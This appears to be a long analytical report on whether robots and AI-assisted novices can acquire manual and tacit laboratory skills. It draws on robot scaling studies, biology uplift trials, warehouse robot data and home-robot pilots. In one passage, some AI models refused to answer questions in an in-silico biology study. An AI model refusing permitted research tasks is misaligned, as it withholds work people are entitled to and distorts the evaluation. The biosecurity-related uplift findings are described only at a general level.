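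Figure's scaling result for Helix 2.5 concerns only prediction error. The company trained four models of the same size on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and kept the later training the same. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily with each doubling of the data. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change across the runs, according to Tencent Technology. However, four models covering an eightfold range are a weak basis for predicting what happens with a hundred times as much data.

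Physical Intelligence ran a test closer to Figure's 30 homes. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation to new settings, more than agility or dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. The company varied the number of homes in the training data and measured how well the robot did chores in a new home, rather than its prediction error. With about 100 training homes, the robot did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test home itself. This suggests that a robot may need data from many homes, but not millions, to learn simple tidying.

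A robot's success rate may not change in proportion to its prediction error, because mistakes accumulate. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and any mistake ruins it, the robot finishes only 37% of the time. Raising the chance per step to 99.9% raises this to 90%. A small improvement in prediction can therefore greatly increase success if it comes at the steps that matter, but it may not increase it at all if the remaining errors are concentrated at one difficult step, such as pushing a plug into its socket.

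Missing force data makes this harder to detect. A model trained on video and hand positions can get steadily better at predicting where a hand will go without learning how hard it presses, so its scaling curve could improve while its success at a contact-rich task stayed low. Scaling results that measure success at tasks such as insertion, with and without touch data, would help a forecaster judge whether human video can replace touch. The results from Figure and Generalist don't include that comparison.

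### What the shortage of data does to computing

If robot data is scarce, companies have less reason to spend heavily on training robot models. Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation (handling objects) typically use about 1% as much training computation as leading AI models in other fields. It collected 26 models that developers had tested on real manipulation tasks, fitted a trend to the 14 that were largest for their time, and compared it with the trend for leading AI models in August 2025.

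The 1% includes the computation used to train any network inside the robot model on web data. Counting only robotics training, the largest run Epoch identified, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. xAI's chatbot model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as many. Epoch left out many models for lack of information, including Google's Gemini Robotics, so the ratio is uncertain. But it found no convincing evidence of larger robot training runs up to July 2025.

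Epoch notes that many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger models. These laboratories have the chips and money to scale up their robot models, so something else must be discouraging them. Epoch suggests scarce data and limited robot hardware as the reasons. If either constraint eases, developers could quickly scale up with computing power they already have, and robots could improve faster than past trends imply.

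However, the gap in computation alone doesn't show that data is the main obstacle. Epoch based that conclusion on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary. A robot also has to choose its next movement quickly, which favours smaller models, and more data would not remove that constraint.

Data can also seem to stop helping when the model is too small. Generalist AI found that models with one billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with six or seven billion kept improving on the same kind of data. Someone who had seen only the smaller models might have concluded that the recordings lacked something essential, such as touch.

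## Trials of laboratory skill learned with AI help

A beginner's failure at a laboratory bench is as easy to misread as a robot's. The beginner may lack a skill that no text can convey, or the instructions may be bad.

Biology became the main test case for tacit knowledge because AI models did so well on written biology tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Governments and AI companies worried that such a model could help an untrained person do harm. A common reassurance was that this person would still lack manual skill and the ability to judge by eye how an experiment is going. Lab work is also convenient to test because a procedure usually yields a product that others can measure.

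### Why written instructions fall short

In the classic study *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser that other researchers had described in print. Nobody who relied on written sources alone got one to work. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser, though some failed even with such contact. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

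One thing the papers left out was that a wire in the laser had to be short. Some early builders had kept it short only because of how they arranged the parts. They didn't know the length mattered, so they didn't mention it. This knowledge had nothing to do with touch, and once somebody noticed the problem, they could explain it in a single sentence.

Collins found a longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat the result, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge and partly because they didn't trust the Russian figures.

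In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is unwritten because of habit, secrecy or a failure to realise that the reader needs it. The short wire is an example.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bound to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. A scientist might describe the physics completely, but the rider would still have to practise.
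- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding a bicycle in traffic depends on local habits about who gives way, which a newcomer learns by spending time among other road users.

A chatbot can pass on relational knowledge once someone has written it down. It can also tell a learner what to practise, but the learner still has to do it. Collective knowledge is harder to classify because a community's writing records many, but not all, of its habits.

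Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, use a similar division but argue that the time needed to learn a skill matters more than why it is tacit. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that following a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and base these estimates on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years rather than on an experiment. If these estimates are right, beginners who spend two months in a laboratory should learn much of the manual work but have more trouble with judgement.

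### Eight weeks at the bench

In summer 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest *uplift trial* (a comparison of what people achieve with and without AI help) so far in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They all received four hours of training in using AI and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other group of 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

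Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five standard tasks, three of which formed the core of a workflow that concerns biosecurity researchers. Staff gave them goals but no procedures, so they had to find a method, learn the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged each sample against fixed standards without knowing which group it came from.

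The success rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Using cells to make a harmless product (core) | 12% | 18% |
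| Measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups were alike.

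The scores without AI are at least as informative about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a mentor. With practice, participants also got better at measuring liquids. So few met the standard at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the rule for moving on to other tasks, but about 80% eventually met the full standard. Both results fit Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn basic handwork in weeks.

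### What so low a completion rate can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and their trial was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

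Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Starting from a completion rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds gives

2 × 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.141,

which corresponds to a completion rate of about 12.4%. The trial would therefore probably have missed a benefit that nearly doubled the number of people who finished. For a tripling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 17.5%, the chance of detection was 73%. The trial is good evidence that AI did not transform what these beginners could do, but poor evidence that it gave them no useful help.

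To measure partial progress, the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because someone who fails at an early step also misses every later one. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

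Another statistical model, which pooled results from all five tasks, estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but ran it because so few people had finished. The best reading of the trial is that AI helped modestly, but another trial would have to confirm this.

### What forecasters expected

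Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the outcome. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

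| Group | People | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both what beginners could do and how much AI would help them. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts of both completion rates were the furthest off. They expected almost a third of untrained people to finish without AI. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, though a group of 17 is too small to support a firm conclusion about virologists.

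The virologists' forecasts look more accurate when judged by the relative increase they predicted. They expected AI to raise the completion rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate. Hong and colleagues' pooled model put the increase for the three core tasks at about a third, with a wide margin of error. The virologists' main mistake may therefore have been their estimate of how well people do without AI. Forecasters need that baseline to predict AI's effect on a skill, but nobody had measured it on a large scale before this trial.

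After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely even though chance alone would often move the result of a trial this size by three percentage points.

### Larger gains on screen

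Beginners gained much more from AI when they worked entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only internet access got about 5% right, while those who also had AI got more than 17% right. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

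Older models can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Zhang and colleagues' participants used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which belong to the same generation as the models in Active Site's trial. Even the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical bench task, 2.62, is below the threefold gain on screen. The tasks differed and both figures are uncertain, but strong performance on written questions was clearly a poor guide to how much a model would help at the bench.

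One reason is that a novice at a computer can hand in the model's answer. Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one set, models alone scored 49%, novices with AI 25%, and experts 33%. The study therefore largely measured the models' own ability, minus what was lost when people misunderstood or overruled their answers.

AI didn't help on only one set, for which the researchers had given participants the main scientific paper they needed. The internet-only group scored 58% on this set, and the group with AI scored 53%. This comparison is less reliable than the others because some models refused to answer and the instructions to participants were missing a section. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit on the other sets came from finding the right information.

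### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller hands-on trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The researchers asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an earlier model than those in the other two studies.

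On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. With groups this small, one person's performance could change the result. An expert helped people who got stuck, which probably explains why a much larger share of participants finished than in Active Site's trial.

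The researchers' observations are more useful than the count. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and speak. They found it distracting, and its voice or frequent questions annoyed some of them. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Most volunteers ended up relying on the written instructions. The text-only o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

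The imaginary button came from a lack of knowledge about a particular machine. A photograph or the right manual would have corrected the error, and no measurement of force or touch would have helped.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Low scores at the bench don't necessarily show that hand skill can't be taught through text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of Active Site's trial, found that many of the failures had another cause. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any handwork, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. Both choices can be made entirely on a computer.

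The AI group's shortage of hand skill may have been less serious than it first looked. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that 33 people had used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of them with a suitable method. Since 12 of these 29 succeeded, the success rate for the handwork could be as high as 41%.

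If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at lab work.

Errors of this kind better explain why AI didn't help than why the task was hard, since the internet-only group had about the same success rate with no AI to mislead it. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better chatbot would make little difference if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, but if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, success rates should rise as models improve, even if nobody collects any new kind of data.

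These models did well on set questions about biology, but the analysis also found that they often failed to guide a beginner through a step that needed only a computer. The physical nature of lab work therefore explains only part of the gap between the models' test results and their usefulness in the lab. Another part is that helping someone who doesn't know what to ask is different from answering a well-written question.

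Neither laboratory trial tests whether a learner needs touch data, because all the participants had a normal sense of touch. They could feel the resistance of a plunger and adjust with practice. A robot without touch sensors could not, so a chatbot's success in coaching people would be weak evidence that the robot could do the same work.

### Newer models, practised users and cameras

The models in these trials are now old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, the effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the findings and weakened for another 34%. Most of the effects that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as inventing citations. The retests covered what models write, so they don't show how quickly findings about human bench work go out of date.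 Rodriguez and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants and handle badly written questions better.

Forecasters who accept that analysis should expect a completion rate above the 7% predicted for a repeat in 2026, but not a very large rise unless they have reason to think the other core tasks have become easier too. Only 18% of the AI group completed the production task. No repeat with newer models appears to be public. METR, which employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and recommends running such trials about every six months. Leading developers released four new models during the first trial.

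Some kinds of judgement remain difficult even for the newest models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment from the evidence available at the time. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

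*LabBench* compared answers with what the laboratory had actually decided, though another choice might sometimes have been just as good. Even so, the result resembles what Jia and colleagues say about people, who take longest to learn judgement. It also doesn't involve a missing sense, such as touch, because the agents had the written records. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because earlier tests often used figures that scientists had selected for publication, which leave out much of the ambiguity of daily work.

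Participants' inexperience with AI may also explain the weak results. METR points out that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped diagnose the problem. But people who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because struggling participants may have asked more questions.

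Step-by-step coaching through a camera might supply some of what text leaves out. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey things like sterile technique better than written exchanges do. A coach that watched the learner could also point out mistakes, which a video can't do. The Los Alamos volunteers had a poor experience with an early version of such coaching, but they complained mostly about distraction and invented details, which developers can fix without adding touch sensors.

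### Leaving the handwork to others

AI can also contribute to laboratory work without teaching anyone to do it. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a common procedure and trained scientists carried them out. The company worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a harmless test system. For one stage of the procedure, the model suggested eight to ten variations in each of five rounds and received the results of each round before the next. It also proposed 13 versions of a second stage in a single round.

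The best version of the first stage was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, and the best version of the second was 36 times as efficient. Together they produced a 79-fold improvement. The scientists measured each variation only once in the first screen, so lucky results were likely to rank highest, and many of the top variations did worse when retested. The final figures come from repeated experiments, though they apply to this particular set-up.

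The larger gain came from a simple change in handling that biologists usually avoid because they consider the material too fragile, but the material tolerated it well. A community's unwritten habits can include unnecessary precautions as well as useful experience. GPT-5 found this unnecessary precaution without any physical experience of handling materials, though it needed measurements of the outcome, which the scientists could send as numbers.

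This arrangement bypasses the skill that Active Site's beginners lacked. A forecast that AI will speed up research in well-staffed laboratories can therefore come true even if chatbots never coach novices well. OpenAI's result is little help in forecasting what an untrained person can do alone.

OpenAI and its partners also tested whether a robot could do the handwork. A language model translated written instructions into robot actions, a vision system located the equipment, and a planning program worked out the movements. The robot carried out the standard procedure and an improved version from the first round. The improvement was 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold improvement when people did the work.

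However, the robot's yield was about a tenth of a person's with both versions. OpenAI suggests that imprecise handling of liquids, poor temperature control and missing nuances of manual technique may be responsible. The robot could still identify the better procedure because the shortfall was about the same for both. It would be much less suitable for a job where the yield itself mattered or the sample was irreplaceable.

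More flexible laboratory robots are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model that can carry out several fixed laboratory procedures in simulation. Its developers say there is still a substantial gap between these results and a system that scientists would trust with a real experiment, because in real laboratories equipment drifts, materials vary and contamination occurs. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that robots built for particular experiments already work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapy.

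## What robots do outside the laboratory in 2026

To score a prediction about robots, a forecaster has to know what robots already do without help. Videos are a poor guide, because a robot that folds one shirt on film may fail with the next, or a person may be steering it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) defined 14 specific tasks and graded the best evidence for each.

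### Epoch AI's grades in February 2026

Rivière and Denain count a robot as autonomous only if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. This excludes teleoperated robots and most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements. For each task they chose whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape. They looked at its reliability, speed and cost, and at *transfer*, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. They used five grades:

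- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots have shown most of the required skills in a controlled setting, with reasonable reliability.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the task in the real world, but in a limited area or on a limited scale.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value.

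The table covers the 11 tasks that involve handling objects.

| Task | Grade | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Production | Worked in real warehouses at about human speed | Much ability to move around |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy in an uncut hour, at a quarter of human speed | Real-world use; other kinds of parcel |
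| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with a full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Inserted four kinds of rigid connector every time, at 27 seconds each | Flexible cables in a cramped case |
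| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | Turned keys, laced shoes and put earphones in their case | New keys, locks and shoes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces | One robot that does the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a full bag out of a building | Removing the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Poured water from a can, partly onto leaves and the floor | Accuracy; new plants and pots |
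| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Held one type of plank while a person drove the screws | Tools, varied parts and long plans |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat and made an omelette | Complete recipes, and learning new ones |

The other three tasks involve getting around. Robots inspect underwater sites commercially, and they deliver food and carry people through buildings in pilot schemes.

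A grade depends heavily on how Rivière and Denain define the task. Ambi's machines already sort parcels commercially, and Amazon's Robin arms also handle packages. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports more than two million test picks on stations like Robin's, with 20% fewer failures when a learned model adjusted each pick. But the parcel task in the table also requires a robot to turn packages and spread out plastic ones so that a scanner can read the barcodes. The definition matters for laundry too. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and reported that 99% were good enough. A prediction that "robots will fold laundry commercially" had arguably come true for towels before February 2026, but not for a family's washing.

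### How Amazon's Vulcan handles varied items

The table's only production grade is based mainly on Amazon's Vulcan robots, which put stock onto warehouse shelves and take it off. They can measure force. Amazon says that when older industrial robots hit something unexpected, they either made an emergency stop or smashed through it, often without detecting the contact.

Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe how the system puts stock away. The shelves are fabric bins with elastic bands across the front, and people fill them by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The robotic version works as follows:

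1. A person takes each item out of a crate, rejects damaged goods and liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots.
2. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software that can see through the bands estimates how much room each bin has.
3. A planning program compares up to 32 waiting items with up to 52 bins and looks for a match that is quick and likely to succeed.
4. One machine hooks the bands aside. A robot arm brings the item, held between two paddles, and slides a thin metal plank into the bin to push the contents together if necessary.
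5. A sensor at the base of the plank measures the force, and the plank's position shows how much room it has made.
6. If the item fits, small conveyor belts on the paddles feed it into the bin. If not, the robot sends it back to wait for another bin.

Pushing on the contents shows how far they will compress, which cameras can't measure. Estimates of free space from cameras alone were too low by 36 mm on average. Adding force data from an earlier push reduced this bias to 0.15 mm. Individual estimates still varied nearly as much, with a standard deviation of 34 mm instead of 40 mm, so most of the uncertainty remained.

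Amazon also used these measurements to train a network that predicts the available space from a photograph and a text description of the bin's contents. In tests on past data, its typical error was about 2.5 cm, compared with 4.0 cm for the method in use. A model can therefore partly infer a missing physical measurement from pictures and text, but this one needed many real measurements to learn from.

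Human checkers classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. The robots stowed the item correctly in 85.9% and returned it unharmed in 9.3%. The remaining 4.8% involved a defect, usually a dropped item, but only 0.24% involved damage. The robots succeeded in 91% of attempts when the item went straight into free space and 67% when they first had to push other items aside. In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243.

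Taking items off the shelves is harder in one respect, because the robot has to pick the item a customer ordered and can't choose an easier one. According to Huxiu's *After a Million Robots, Amazon Is Still Solving the Picking Problem* (2026), Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in early 2025, but about 19.4% of requests went to people because the robot couldn't find a workable plan. If each remaining request led to one attempt, the robot completed about 73% of all requests. Each failure can send a whole shelf on an extra trip to a human worker.

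These figures are well below 99%, the reliability that Rivière and Denain's definition of the task requires and that roboticists told them such warehouse robots achieve. Some of the difference may come from improvements since early 2025, or from counting harmless failed attempts differently. Vulcan can be useful at 86% because most of its failures leave the item unharmed and waste less than 20 seconds on average.

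Amazon's Vulcan robot can work in warehouses because the lighting and shelf layout stay the same, and people remove unsuitable items beforehand and handle whatever the robot can't. Amazon estimates that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the items in its warehouses, according to The Robot Report. That is enough when people work nearby, but a household robot that could handle only 75% of the dishes would leave its owner to finish every load. Even at Amazon, few robots do this kind of work. The company had more than a million robots in October 2026, but Huxiu reports that only a few thousand were arms that pick up goods or packages.

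### Homes and factories by December 2026

In July 2026, the start-up Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected San Francisco residents for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Another start-up, Gatsby, had sent a humanoid to a customer there in May for a flat fee of $150, according to the newsletter Superhuman AI.

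Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the company's robot remotely with help from AI, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. In August, Koch told CBS News (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*) that the robot didn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum. By November, co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. For many other jobs, including making beds and folding laundry, an operator still performed the motions and the robot copied them.

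Weinzierl was speaking to MIT Technology Review, whose reporter had booked the service without at first saying they were a journalist. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that on the first visit the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that in early December a person still operated every robot and Tau usually sent two to each home. If each robot has its own operator, such a visit takes about as much human time as sending two cleaners.

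Tau's service is still useful evidence about touch. Its operators see through the robot's cameras, and none of these accounts mentions that they can feel what it touches. If they can't, sight and simple claws are enough for a person to do many chores slowly, and the robot mainly lacks the operator's judgement and skill for those chores.

The household trial in China is at an earlier stage than some headlines suggest. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, reported in June that 100 SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing, but they also quote Zhu Zheng, co-founder of GigaAI, which makes the robot, as saying that trials in real households would open in the third quarter. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) also describes the 100-home trial as a plan.

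Shen and Du describe robots working in a model apartment in Wuhan, where one served breakfast in under eight minutes and another folded clothes. GigaAI says the robots plan and carry out chores on their own from spoken commands. However, they had trained on site for up to a month, so the demonstration does not show that they could do the same in a new home. Neither article gives a success rate or independent measurements of how often people intervened.

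Other home robots have relied on hidden help. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's Neo in 2025, the robot did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025).

Factory pilots involve more autonomous work, but almost all the figures come from the companies. Figure's humanoid at a BMW plant loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to Live in the Future. That is about one part every 50 seconds in a single repetitive job. The total doesn't show how often the robot failed or needed help. Rivière and Denain also report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, with a claimed 99% reliability at human speed. The claim is notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag.

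Most humanoid robots are probably not yet doing productive work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Barclays estimates that 90% of the humanoids deployed that year went to industrial settings, according to CBS News. Both estimates may be right, since a company can put a robot in a factory just to test it.

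These developments don't clearly move any household task in the table up to pilot deployment. Tau's robots don't meet the autonomy test for most chores, and Figure's trial of Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes was an experiment, although it strengthens the case for tidying and folding. In October, the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could reliably do the whole laundry process, from sorting clothes to ironing them. In September, an analyst at UBS Securities said in China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) that humanoids had not reached a true commercial turning point.

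### Touch or transfer?

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck, which would mean that developers mainly need more varied training. Brooks argues that robots can't become dexterous without touch, in which case more varied training won't be enough unless it includes touch data.

Few tests measure how well robots transfer their skills to new settings. Companies rarely show a robot succeeding with a new lock or in a new kitchen, and Rivière and Denain sensibly don't assume that it would. But the lack of demonstrations doesn't show how badly the robot would do. In Physical Intelligence's test of π0.5, for example, the robot did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a model trained in that home, so the unfamiliar surroundings explained little of what still went wrong.

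Physical Intelligence's robots turn keys and spread peanut butter without force sensors, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's explanation. The designer of those challenges said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. But Rivière and Denain list the absence of contact forces as one reason getting around is easier for robots than handling things.

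Missing touch can also look like poor transfer. A robot that has practised hundreds of times on one lock may learn exactly where to push, without needing touch. With a new lock, it might need touch to get the key in. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test robots with and without touch on familiar and unfamiliar locks. If touch helped much more with the unfamiliar ones, Brooks and Epoch AI would be describing the same weakness.

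Reports of robot failures are seldom detailed enough to show what caused them. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) is unusually specific about the errors of a robot that packed bags into boxes. Common ones included picking up several bags at once and leaving a bag only partly in the box. The table sorts these and other failures by their most likely cause.

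| Likely cause | What went wrong | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Clear packaging, partly hidden by the edge of a bin, jammed when Vulcan pushed on the contents | The cameras had overestimated the available space |
| Touch | A soft toy bent over the edge of a bin and fell without Vulcan detecting it | Soft items transmit too little force for the sensor |
| Hardware | Tau's robot kept stalling | Tau said heat had shut down the operator's equipment |
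| Planning | Vulcan crushed some very light boxes | It squeezed every item with the same force, 80 newtons |
| Planning, perhaps perception | Vulcan passed 19.4% of picking requests to people | It found no workable plan, possibly because it couldn't see a way to reach the item |
| Transfer | No clear case | Nobody compared the same job with familiar and unfamiliar objects |
| Impossible to tell | Tau's robot left taps dripping and knocked things over | Poor vision, missing touch, clumsy claws or an operator's mistake could each explain it |
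| Impossible to tell | The packing robot took several bags or left one sticking out | Touch might have revealed either error, but so might a better camera angle |
| Impossible to tell | A household robot spilled water while grasping a mug, in user reports that Shen and Du mention | The reports give no sensor data |

Vulcan's failures are the easiest to classify because Amazon recorded forces and had people check the results. A lack of touch sensing doesn't simply explain them. For the soft toy, Hudson and colleagues suggest that the robot should watch the item as it goes in, which means that a robot that already measures force needed to use its cameras better. For the crushed boxes, they propose adjusting the grip to the item's weight, which requires better planning but no new sensor.

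Comparing success rates between tasks also doesn't establish why robots fail. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a company paper, three models controlled the same robot. They succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts to pick up and place objects, but in only 15% to 40% of attempts to fit a bag into a bin. The bag is soft, but the task also requires two hands and several steps, so touch, planning or more practice might each have helped.

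### What demonstrations and company figures can show

An uncut video of an autonomous robot shows that the robot can do a task at least once under the conditions filmed, but not how often it fails, how many attempts the company discarded, or whether it could handle a different object.

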